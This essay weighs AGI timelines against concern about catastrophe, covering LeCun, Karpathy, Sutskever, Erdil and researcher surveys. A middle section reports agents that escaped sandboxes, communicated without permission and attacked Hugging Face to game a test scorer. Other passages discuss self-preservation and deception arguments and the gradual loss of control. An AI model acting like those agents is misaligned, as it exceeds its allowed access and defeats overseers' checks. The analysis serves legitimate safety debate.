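Under Plan A, a more ambitious proposal from the group that wrote *AI 2027*, the United States and China would pause training of the most advanced models until researchers had made enough progress on aligning AI's goals with human intentions. People would hand over control to safe, superintelligent AI only in 2040, about 14 years after the proposal, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*. Many critics consider the plan unrealistic, so the date isn't a measurement of how long safety takes, but it does show that some people who have thought about the problem in detail are planning for well over a decade.

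The assumption about other problems is harder to dismiss, because time and money are limited. It supports spending less on AGI safety than on more pressing problems, but it doesn't support spending nothing. Lawmakers also don't always have to choose. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act lists loss of control in the same passage as risks such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. Ng himself asked the Senate to fund government agencies to study and quantify the risks of AI, including catastrophic ones. Views about which problems are more pressing can also change. In 2015 Ng's bigger worry was that machines would displace workers very quickly, but by May 2026 he was writing in The Batch (2026) that stories of mass unemployment from AI were irresponsible and damaging.

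### When waiting is reasonable

These disagreements are easier to judge using lead time, the number of years needed to develop and adopt adequate safeguards. Waiting is safe only if the lead time is shorter than the time until the earliest AGI arrival worth taking seriously. In the notation used earlier, if work starts in year s and the lead time is L, the safeguards are ready in year s + L, and the chance that AGI arrives first is P(s + L).

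Suppose, for illustration, that the remaining lead time is 15 years, on top of the work researchers have already done. If the remaining work starts in 2026, the safeguards are ready in 2041. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose forecast is among the slower ones, give about a 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2039. On that forecast, starting today is too late in at least a fifth of cases.

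The next table uses the same forecast to show the latest year in which work could start, depending on how large a chance of being unprepared one accepts.

| Lead time | Latest start for a 20% chance that AGI comes first | Latest start for a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2034 | 2045 |
| 10 years | 2029 | 2040 |
| 15 years | 2024 | 2035 |
| 25 years | 2014 | 2025 |

Someone who is confident that five years of preparation would be enough could wait until 2034 to start, if she accepted a one-in-five chance that AGI would arrive before she was ready. That is a large chance to accept if the result could be extinction. If the first 20 percentage points of the forecast are spread evenly between 2026 and 2039, the chance of arrival reaches 5% in about three years. Anyone who wanted to keep the chance of being unprepared below 5% would have to start now and finish within that time.

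Starting now is worthwhile even though AGI may still come before the work is finished, because waiting makes that more likely. With a lead time of 15 years and the same even spread between the panel's dates, the chance that AGI comes first is about 24% if work starts in 2026 and about 41% if it starts in 2036. Unfinished safeguards may also be better than none.

Waiting makes much more sense for someone who is nearly certain that AGI is remote. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a forum post, claims that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. In January 2026 the commenter fergusq replied that the chance in any single decade is far less than 1% unless there is evidence to the contrary, and that little or no such evidence exists. If the same figure applies to AGI, someone who needs 15 years to prepare could wait until 2036 to start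 and still face less than a 2.5% chance that AGI would arrive before they finished. The arithmetic is correct, but the premise requires far more confidence than the expert panel has.

Ng's timeline in 2015 was long enough to make waiting reasonable. If AGI were 200 years away, work on safeguards that took 50 years to develop could start 150 years later. His current timeline is too short for that. If "decades away" means at least two decades from 2025, the earliest arrival is 2045. Work on safeguards that take five years could then start as late as 2040, but work on those that take 15 would have to start by 2030, and work on those that take 25 should have started by 2020. Ng can still consistently decline to worry, because he thinks catastrophe is extremely unlikely whenever AGI arrives.

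## The argument that advanced AI will stay under control whenever it comes

Yann LeCun dismisses the risk of extinction even though he expects machines to surpass people. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, he said that an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge eventually, though not within three years, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He therefore needs a reason other than timing for his lack of fear, unlike Ng, whose old argument was that AGI is too distant to worry about.

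LeCun's case has five main premises, which he has put forward at various times since 2022. We can see how much each one depends on AGI being far off by supposing that everyone knew it would arrive in five years.

| Premise | Does it depend on the date? | If AGI were five years away |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs won't lead to human-level intelligence | Yes | It would be false, or beside the point because another method was about to work |
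| Progress will be gradual | Partly | It could still be true, but the steps would come quickly |
| Intelligence brings no wish to dominate | No | It would be as true or false as it is now |
| Engineers can build in objectives and guardrails | Not in principle | They would have five years to learn how |
| Repeated testing will make AI safe, as it did aircraft | Partly | They would have much less time than aircraft engineers had |

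LeCun also attacks the motives of people who disagree with him. On 22 November 2026 he accused Dario Amodei of hyping the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models and leave Amodei in control, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026). Amodei had said in July that Anthropic never advocated such a ban. Neither this accusation nor Ng's similar one against AI companies bears on how dangerous AI is.

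### Language models and world models

LeCun complains that LLMs handle language much better than they understand the physical world. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and that fully self-driving cars don't exist, although a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) also reports his explanation that LLMs are good at coding and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences, but that most information in the real world is much harder to predict.

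His alternative is a world model, a system that learns how the world behaves and predicts the consequences of its own actions. His design for one, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a simplified representation of the next scene in a video instead of every pixel, much as a physicist describes a gas by its temperature and ignores the individual molecules. In October 2025 LeCun told a symposium in Seoul that LLMs would reach their limit within five years and that world models would take over, according to ZDNet Korea's *얀 르쿤 "5년 내 LLM 한계…AI의 다음 혁명은 월드 모델"* (2025).

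LeCun thinks AGI has to wait for world models, but he left Meta partly to build them faster. In June 2026 he said his company's systems might go "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", according to Observer. At Sciences Po he argued that only superhuman AI could cause the dangers Amodei describes, and that LLMs are nowhere near it. Alliancy concluded that the world models LeCun wants to build seem to be the systems people should worry about.

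In June, LeCun said that building better LLMs could be a path to human-level AI, though "kind of a slow way". By September, he was saying that they were not a viable path at all.

LeCun came closest to Ng's old argument when he replied to a researcher who had left OpenAI in May 2024 and called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people. LeCun said that somebody should first have some idea of how to design a system smarter than a house cat. According to *Un pionier al Inteligenței Artificiale spune că AI rivalizează cu animalele*, a Romanian account of a Wall Street Journal profile from that October, he credits cats with a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory and some ability to reason and plan, and he thought the leading AI systems had none of these. That was a reason to wait in 2024, but it would be a poor one if AGI were five years away, since work on control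 might take longer than that.

### Gradual progress

In Seoul LeCun also said that AI develops gradually across many fields, so an AI with superpowers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). How gradual progress is differs from how soon AGI arrives, since many small steps could reach AGI in five years and a sudden jump could happen in 2070.

If AI improved in small steps, people would get the early warning that Ng expects. This would help whenever advanced AI arrives, but how much depends on whether people fix the faults in weaker systems before building stronger ones. Gradual progress also doesn't rule out losing control, which Karpathy expects to happen slowly.

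LeCun's hopes for his own company don't fit this premise very well. He told the VivaTech conference in June that the company's work could be "a complete change of the blueprints of intelligent systems". If a new design proved much better than LLMs, companies could train it in the huge data centres already built for LLMs, and it might improve much faster than LLMs did.

### No wish to dominate

LeCun bases his belief that intelligence brings no desire to dominate on comparisons with people and other animals. He told TIME in 2023 that the most intelligent people mostly don't want to be leaders, and that the desire to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies. In his view, orangutans are clever but not social, so they have no desire to dominate anybody.

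Stuart Russell replies that a machine can be dangerous without any such desire. In his best-known example, a robot with no survival instinct and no interest in power is told to fetch the coffee. It can't do that if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stop people from doing so. Almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable machine some reason to keep running and to acquire resources.

LeCun answered this in an online debate with Russell in 2019. He said the robot's reason to protect itself would disappear once it had delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without adding safeguards. This is a reasonable answer, but it implies that a machine without an instinct to dominate could still be dangerous unless engineers can write the safeguards.

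Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that machines much smarter than us with their own preservation goals would be like a competitor to humanity, according to *Yoshua Bengio, parrain de l'IA, met en garde contre le risque d'extinction*. The same article describes experiments in which an AI forced to choose between preserving itself or its mission and saving a person's life might sacrifice the person. Researchers set up those choices deliberately, so the results are evidence that AI systems can behave this way, but not of how often they would. The results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that self-preservation appears only in animals that evolved it.

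### Objectives and guardrails

LeCun thinks engineers can make AI safe by hard-wiring its objectives. He told TIME that such a system "by construction" couldn't produce an output that broke its guardrails. This is a much stronger promise than companies can now make about LLMs. In Seoul he said developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, but this only makes those answers less likely.

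He had set out the design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The system's world model predicts the result of each of several possible actions. A cost module scores these results, and the system chooses the action whose predicted result has the lowest cost.

The cost has two parts. The first is an intrinsic cost, which the system can't change and which works roughly like pain and hunger in animals. The second is a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost so that the system can plan further ahead.

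The guarantee is therefore only as good as the predictions and the cost function. If the cost falls when people look pleased, the system might please them by doing useful work or by lying about work it hasn't done. Engineers could add a guardrail against lying, but they would have to define lying so that the system could recognise it in its own predictions, including kinds of lie nobody had thought of.

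The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made the most detailed criticism of this design in 2023. He pointed out that LeCun's paper offers a few ideas about what the intrinsic cost might contain, but doesn't specify it or explain in technical detail why a machine that had it would be controllable or kind. Byrnes argued that a machine built on those ideas would probably have no concern for human welfare and would have reasons to escape control and seek power, including by deceiving people. He thinks the architecture might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem that is still open.

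LeCun agrees, telling TIME that making superintelligent AI safe was a complicated engineering problem "that we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody had a good design for such a system yet. He is much more confident than Byrnes, though, that the solution will come. He thinks writing guardrails is easier than people claim because it is somewhat like writing laws. But legislators write laws for people who already share most of their moral sense, and they often close a loophole only after someone has used it.

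Engineers might close loopholes in the same way. In the 2019 debate, LeCun suggested that they could add new terms to an objective when a machine misbehaved. That works as long as the machine doesn't resist the change. Russell's robot would have the same reason to resist a change to its objective as to resist being switched off, because either could stop it from fetching the coffee.

Good guardrails would work equally well at any date, so in principle this premise still holds if AGI is five years away. But someone would have to design them in that time, and companies would have to adopt them. Most of those companies are now building LLMs, which don't work the way LeCun's design does. His confidence about guardrails is easier to defend if AGI is far off, even though he doesn't include that timeline in his argument.

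### The aircraft comparison

LeCun expects engineers to keep advanced AI under control by testing it. He told TIME that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without testing it, and hoped it wouldn't blow up. Airliners became very safe through decades of careful engineering. In Seoul, he said that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place.

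He is right that being able to imagine a disaster doesn't prove that engineers can't prevent it. He says anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, while designing a reliable one takes expertise. But TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that trial and error in aviation had led to thousands of passenger deaths. Those crashes made later aircraft safer because investigators could study the wreckage and engineers could change the design. If an AI system permanently took control away from people, they could not correct the design afterward.

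Suppose the first generation of AGI has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and engineers learn so fast that they halve this chance with each generation. The total risk over all generations is then about 19%, and more than half of it comes from the first. Learning from failures can't reduce that first 10%, because no AGI will have failed before then.

Developers can learn from weaker systems, whose failures people can survive, much as test pilots fly a new aircraft slowly before they fly it fast. This should catch many problems, but it assumes that strong systems fail in the same ways as weak ones. A weak system may behave well only because it can't escape control, so its behaviour is poor evidence of what a system that could escape would do. If a system has a reason to avoid being switched off, it also has a reason to pass its tests, which makes passing them weaker evidence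 that it is safe.

Aircraft safety also depends on regulators, who have to approve a new engine before airlines can use it. LeCun doesn't want the equivalent for AI. At Sciences Po he said governments should regulate uses of AI, such as in health and transport, under existing rules, rather than the technology itself. That would cover an AI system that flies a plane or reads an X-ray, but might not cover a dangerous system a company was still testing internally.

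### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of this kind, which measured how well several OpenAI models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

LeCun told Forlini that incidents like this were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments where OpenAI was running them, were "leaky and horribly designed". On this reading, the attack resulted from bad security and is not evidence that AI is escaping human control.

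OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), supports much of what he says about security. The company acknowledges that it ran the test without the safeguards it gives customers and without the monitoring it used on most of its internal coding agents. It later found that the standard ChatGPT set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

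OpenAI had warnings too. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, one of its teams noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several other signs. A smaller failure came before a bigger one, roughly as LeCun's belief in gradual progress would predict. But the smaller failure didn't help OpenAI prevent the bigger one, because the people who led the response in July hadn't understood what the earlier activity meant.

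LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly as they were asked is much harder to defend. OpenAI says the agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks and that no human directed the dangerous actions. In its technical report, the company called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

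Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents joined in even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI found that some other agents refused, one of them because it judged the activity "clearly unethical".

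There was no sign of a wish to dominate. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and the investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could pass anyway. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own analysis said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). LeCun can fairly take this as support for his view of intelligence and domination. But the attack is also uncomfortably close to Russell's coffee robot, because the agents took access they weren't supposed to have in pursuit of a narrow goal.

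*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* has its limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. A commenter on the LessWrong copy wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. Anyone who expects AI to become safe the way aircraft did should probably want this too.

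Bengio sees the summer's incidents as the loss of control that people like him had long expected, according to Imaz Press' *"On perd le contrôle", met en garde le pionnier de l'IA*. One of the independent investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. LeCun could be right that OpenAI could have prevented the attack and still be wrong to have "zero concerns". OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out by finding flaws that nobody knew about. More capable agents will presumably find more of them, so his confidence depends on companies always taking precautions that OpenAI, one of the world's best-funded AI companies, didn't take in July.

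### Superintelligence as science fiction

Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer now at the French research institute Inria, largely shares LeCun's view of the incident. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview for the newspaper Libération, he blamed it mainly on bad engineering practice. He said OpenAI had run "rather stupid experiments" in which it let the agents do anything and encouraged them. He added that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

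Jordan uses chemical plants to complain that AI companies don't behave like engineers, whereas LeCun uses aircraft to argue that AI will become safe. Someone who agreed with Jordan's complaint could reasonably become more worried about AI, particularly as Jordan expects more such episodes.

Jordan isn't worried about extinction because he doesn't take superintelligence seriously. He calls it "a science-fiction term", though not an absurd one. By his account, Hinton believes that scientists have worked out how the brain learns, that they can reproduce it in silicon and copy it as often as they like, and that combining what the copies learn will produce exponential growth and then superintelligence. Jordan says none of these steps is credible.

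Jordan has good reason to doubt that anyone understands the brain well enough to reproduce it. The steps about copying are harder to dismiss, since companies already run thousands of copies of the same model. In July, separate agents shared their discoveries, and OpenAI says this took their abilities well beyond what any single agent might have achieved. This is a crude version of what Jordan says Hinton has in mind, though it is far from exponential growth.

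Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, rejects the idea of AGI itself. In April 2024 he told the New York Times that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he didn't believe in AGI. He was more concerned about the influence of American AI companies on other cultures. If AGI were five years away, Mensch would be wrong, but Jordan could still argue that machines as capable as people won't turn into anything much more powerful. LeCun could accept both AGI and superintelligence and still expect people to stay in charge.

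## Insiders who expect slower progress and still see serious danger

Like LeCun, several people who have built leading AI systems doubt that AGI will arrive in the next few years, but they think it will be dangerous when it comes. They worry about different dangers, and some have changed their forecasts a great deal since 2025.

### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy's forecast of about ten years came mostly from intuition. By October 2025 he had spent about 15 years hearing people in AI make predictions and seeing how they turned out, and he thought the remaining problems were solvable but difficult. "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me," he said in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*.

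He was objecting to claims that 2025 would be the year of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. He said agents couldn't yet do an intern's job because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them. His ten-year estimate is for fixing those problems. His definition of AGI also includes physical work, which he expects machines to take over after digital work, so AGI as he defines it could take longer.

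His five years in charge of self-driving at Tesla also made him cautious. In about 2014, a Waymo car drove him around Palo Alto perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close, but it still took a long time. He calls the work a "march of nines". Getting a system to work 90% of the time is the first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work. He thinks Tesla got through two or three nines while he was there.

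Karpathy says serious software needs the same reliability, because one mistake can leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. Part of his reason for expecting slow progress is therefore that AI's mistakes can do great harm. But the risk of harm slows AI down only where people insist on reliability. A company willing to accept less reliable agents could deploy them sooner, and they would be more dangerous.

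Karpathy also expected AI to leave economic growth at about 2% a year. He had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in the GDP figures and couldn't find them, because each technology spread so slowly that its impact blended into the existing trend. Patel objected that AGI would be different because it would replace labour, as if billions of skilled people had joined the economy. Patel pointed out that growth rose from about 0.2% to 2% with the Industrial Revolution, and that Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew by more than 10% a year for decades. Karpathy said he was willing to change his mind, but he thought Patel was assuming a sudden jump that had no precedent.

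Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't think this position is defensible. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he complains that Karpathy is partly denying the premise of AGI. The objection is fair, because if machines could do every valuable job as well as people, and companies could copy them cheaply, it is hard to see why the economy would grow no faster than it did with the iPhone. But Karpathy's worry about control doesn't depend on slow growth, and if he is wrong about growth, people will have less time to notice what is happening.

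### How people could lose control gradually

Karpathy expects automation to begin with simple, repetitive jobs. In a call centre, he imagines AI doing 80% of the work and passing the other 20% to people, who would each also supervise about five AIs. He expects similar arrangements to spread across the economy. At this stage people would still be in charge and understand the work, because many of them used to do it.

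As AI spreads, fewer people understand how the whole system works. Suppose the call centre belongs to a bank, and its AI starts dealing directly with other AIs that detect fraud and approve loans. After some years, the staff who did these jobs by hand have left. When the bank refuses a loan, its managers can see which system made the decision but can't explain why, and they can't easily turn it off because nobody is left to do its work.

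The systems also act for competing people and companies. Karpathy imagines them gradually becoming more autonomous until some "go rogue and the others fight them off". He doesn't explain in detail why their owners would allow this, but competition is a plausible reason. A bank that checks every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, so each bank has a reason to check less.

Patel questioned whether losing understanding means losing control. He said the US President has a great deal of power without understanding most of what the government does. Karpathy agreed that the two are different and said he expected people to lose both. He suggested that individuals might still control the AIs working for them while society as a whole lost control over the results.

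Karpathy's scenario is very different from a sudden takeover, in which one AI, or a group working together, becomes much more capable than people and seizes power. People could in principle prevent a sudden takeover by switching off the AI responsible in time, but in Karpathy's scenario there may be no point at which that would work. Each step is a decision that somebody had a good reason to make, and reversing it becomes harder every year. This could happen without any AI being much smarter than people or wanting to rule them, so the worry remains even if LeCun is right that intelligence brings no desire to dominate.

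Karpathy described a process that worries him, but he didn't give a p(doom). He called gradual loss of control and understanding the most likely outcome, but the most likely of several outcomes can still have a probability below 50%. He didn't say it would end in extinction, and whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether people could ever regain control, which he didn't discuss. He said he didn't know what this would look like, and he introduced the competing AIs as something he might put in a science fiction novel. He also called himself optimistic about the technology.

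He expects AGI to arrive slowly because AI still lacks some abilities and the software is unreliable. His reasons for worry are mostly separate, and concern complexity and competition. But because he expects AI to spread slowly through society, he also expects people to lose control slowly.

### Karpathy's change of mind

In November 2025 Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left the rest to agents, but by December agents were writing about 80%, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He said the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence", but he advised people to "watch them like a hawk" because they made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking.

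In October, Karpathy told Patel that AI improving itself was "business as usual", since engineers had always used software to build better software. A few months later he wrote that programming was "nowhere near 'business as usual'", according to NewsX's *Who is Andrej Karpathy?*. In March 2026 he posted "this is what post-agi feels like… i didn't touch anything". He was describing an AI working without his help, not claiming that AGI had arrived. Around the same time he released autoresearch, a program of about 630 lines that edits an AI model, tests the result and tries again. It ran more than 100 experiments in one night.

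In May 2026, Karpathy joined the Anthropic team that trains Claude, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). Seven months earlier, he had used Amodei's idea of geniuses in data centers as an example of the sudden jump he didn't expect.

In October 2026 he wrote that advanced agents could do in weeks what might once have taken very experienced professionals years, and that a few professionals were feeling "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents that can tackle years* reports that he also worried that people struggle to review and understand what thousands of agents produce when they work together. His examples were the Hugging Face attack, which people were still investigating months later, and the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI had just released.

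These remarks fit the first half of his 2025 prediction, that people would lose their understanding of what AI systems do. They are weaker evidence for the second half, because the hundreds of agents in July worked together inside one company, whereas Karpathy had imagined agents competing for different owners, and because OpenAI was able to contain them. He doesn't give a new date for AGI in these remarks, but it would be wrong to quote the ten years as his current forecast, because he has since changed his mind about the agents it was based on.

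### Sutskever and the problem of power

Ilya Sutskever gives a range of dates and a different reason for concern. He co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition system that helped start the deep learning boom, and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. He then founded the company Safe Superintelligence, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

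He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that it would take 5 to 20 years, or until some time between about 2030 and 2045, to build a system that can learn as well as a person and then becomes superhuman. His timeline is long by the ten-year standard only if his median is after 2035, and he didn't give a median. His milestone also differs from Karpathy's because it concerns how well a system learns rather than which jobs it can already do. A system that learned like a person might begin with few skills and pick up a new job within months.

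Sutskever thought current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that making models bigger would keep improving them, but that something important would still be missing. He believes the missing ability is reliable generalisation, which means correctly applying what one has learned to unfamiliar situations.

Sutskever suspects that the same gap makes AI hard to align. An AI has to learn what people value and then act on it in situations its training didn't cover. He says both abilities are fragile, and that both problems may be examples of unreliable generalisation. If he is right, the discovery that makes AGI possible might also make it easier to align. His forecast and his worry also wouldn't be fully independent, since both depend on the same unsolved problem.

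When asked about the danger itself, he said, "The whole problem is the power." He thinks that even if people gave an extremely powerful AI a sensible goal, it might pursue that goal so single-mindedly that they wouldn't like the results. He would like a cap on the power of the strongest systems, or an agreement to restrain them, but he doesn't know how to achieve either.

Sutskever wants companies to build AI that cares about all sentient life. He thinks this may be easier than building AI that cares only about people, because he expects the AI itself to be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so such a goal might not keep humans in control. Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best goal. The plan has a large gap, because an AI could care about all sentient life as intended and still give people's interests very little weight.

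Even the good outcome Sutskever describes partly resembles Karpathy's bad one. Everyone might have a personal AI that earns money for them, represents them in politics, and sends them a short report, to which they reply, "Great, keep it up." Sutskever calls this precarious because the person no longer takes part in events. His solution is for people to become part AI through something like a brain implant, though he says he doesn't like it.

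By the time of the interview, he had already changed his mind about safety. He thought companies should release AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. He predicted that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" once their systems felt powerful, and that fierce competitors would work together on safety. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the industry to pace its development, which is roughly what he predicted, although slowing down would be harder than asking rivals to do so.

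Sutskever's opinions also suit his business. Meta tried to buy his company, Safe Superintelligence, when it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. Safe Superintelligence's appeal to investors depends on current methods being inadequate and on safety being important. This is a reason for caution about both his forecast and his worry, though it doesn't make either wrong.

### Benson-Tilsen's late date and lethal machine

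Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that AGI isn't very likely to come very soon, but he treats it as lethal if it does come. He is a safety researcher who has worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Because he isn't a company insider, his position isn't evidence of what people inside AI companies believe, but it is a clear example of how someone can reject short timelines and be extremely worried.

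Saying that AGI isn't very likely very soon is also a weaker claim than predicting that it will arrive late. To use invented numbers rather than Benson-Tilsen's, someone could give AGI a 15% chance of arriving within ten years and an 80% chance by 2100, and think it would cause an existential catastrophe in 90% of cases. If harm quickly followed arrival, their estimated risk from AGI would be 13.5% over the next ten years and 72% by 2100. Doubting the shortest timelines does little to lower the estimate for the century when someone thinks AGI is so likely to cause a catastrophe once it arrives.

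### Ege Erdil, a harder case

Ege Erdil has been one of the best-known defenders of long timelines. In 2025 he published a case for expecting AGI to take several decades. That same year, he and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked at the research group Epoch AI, launched Mechanize, a company that aimed to automate all work. Patel titled the opening of an interview with them "AGI will take another 3 decades". *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2055 to 2060 as Erdil's median for when the US economy would grow by more than 5% a year, used there as a sign that AGI is in wide use.

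On that podcast, Erdil and his fellow guest questioned the common assumption that AI will lead either to utopia or to extinction. Someone could doubt that those are the only two outcomes and still give extinction a substantial probability. But Erdil was starting a company to automate all work, which would be a strange choice if he expected disaster. In *You Better Mechanize*, Mowshowitz says that many people were unhappy about the founders' move from Epoch, which he calls an AI safety organisation. He adds that the sceptical responses came from people worried that AI might kill everyone.

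In November 2026 Erdil gave Patel a more detailed account of the risk that AI progress will suddenly accelerate. His main disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo is about a "software-only singularity", in which AIs would use a fixed supply of computing power to improve AI research, and the better AIs that resulted would use the same supply more efficiently. If the process continued long enough, it might produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that this will happen, and gives it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years.

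He and Kokotajlo also disagree about how well AIs that greatly outnumbered and outthought people would treat them. They differ in part over how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice. But they agree that antagonising China is a mistake if superintelligence will require a global treaty.

By then Erdil had moved to Google DeepMind, and his median for full automation was 2040, at least 15 years earlier than the median he gave in 2025 for rapid growth. The milestones are different, but full automation would presumably push growth above 5%, so the definitions alone can't explain such a large change. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he had already admitted that some of his November 2023 predictions were too cautious, particularly about mathematics.

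Erdil recalled that his timeline in 2023 had been about ten times as long as Kokotajlo's. The ratio is still similar, since Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, about a year away, and Erdil's median for full automation is about 13 years away. Yet Patel reports that neither thinks they differ hugely on the probability of runaway progress before 2029. They disagree much less about whether society needs a plan now than their medians suggest.

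Erdil belongs somewhere between Karpathy and LeCun. He takes the possibility of very rapid change seriously, but he doesn't expect AI to kill everyone in the next few years, and he thinks it is too early to pause. His 2025 timeline and his decision to found Mechanize look like a case of long timelines and low concern. By late 2026, his timeline was shorter and he clearly wanted preparation. The earlier date may have made him more concerned, but we can't tell because his 2025 statements don't include a comparable estimate of risk.

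### Insiders who expect AGI soon and worry little

In 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said there was a case that early forms of AGI already exist, depending on how one defines the term, according to Banyan Hill's *AI Just Started Improving Itself*, an investment newsletter. He had dismissed Amodei's warnings the year before. His lack of concern therefore can't come from a belief that AGI is decades away.

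Huang is still an imperfect example. Someone can be unworried by an early form of AGI but very afraid of a machine that could do every job better than people, and Huang hasn't given a probability of catastrophe from such a machine. His company also sells the chips that AI developers need, so he has a strong interest in people believing that AI is advancing quickly and is safe.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who joined Google in 2012, has said for more than 25 years that a machine will match human intelligence across a wide range of tasks by 2029, Banyan Hill reports. He is famous for his optimism about what will follow, but he has also written about the dangers of advanced technology.

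A person can consistently expect AGI soon and not worry much about it. An engineer could expect AGI in 2028 and accept LeCun's arguments that it will have no drive to dominate and that people can build in reliable guardrails. She would have little time to test those guardrails, but the early date wouldn't alarm her if she were confident that they would work.

These people show that long timelines can accompany serious concern and that short ones can accompany calm. But they are all famous and are cited here because their views don't follow the expected pattern, so they can't show how common either combination is. According to Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, sees a strong link between how dangerous people think AI is and how much they expect it to speed up research. Karpathy was an exception in 2025, because he expected growth to stay at 2% and still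 thought a gradual loss of control was the most likely outcome. Exceptions like him are consistent with a strong correlation. Even if 90 out of every 100 insiders who expected little speed-up were unworried, the other ten would be easy to find.

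## What surveys and forecasting studies show

Ideally, a researcher would ask several hundred randomly chosen insiders when they expect AGI and how likely it is to end in catastrophe, then check whether those with longer timelines gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. Existing studies each do part of this. The largest cover AI researchers in general, many of whom don't work for AI companies. The studies that look most closely at people's reasons are small, and their organisers chose the participants partly for their views.

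### Thousands of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the largest surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results of two of them. The first, in the summer of 2022, received responses from 738 researchers who had recently published at one of two leading machine learning conferences. The second, in October 2023, received responses from 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. Both groups forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

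In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2060. A year later, after the launch of ChatGPT, it gave a 50% chance by 2047. As a group, the 2023 respondents still had a long timeline of 24 years, yet between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Many respondents who worried about AI were also optimistic about it. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Respondents also broadly agreed that research on reducing AI risks should have a higher priority, so most evidently didn't think 2047 was distant enough for safety research to wait. One possible reason is that the combined forecast also gave a 10% chance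 of high-level machine intelligence by 2027.

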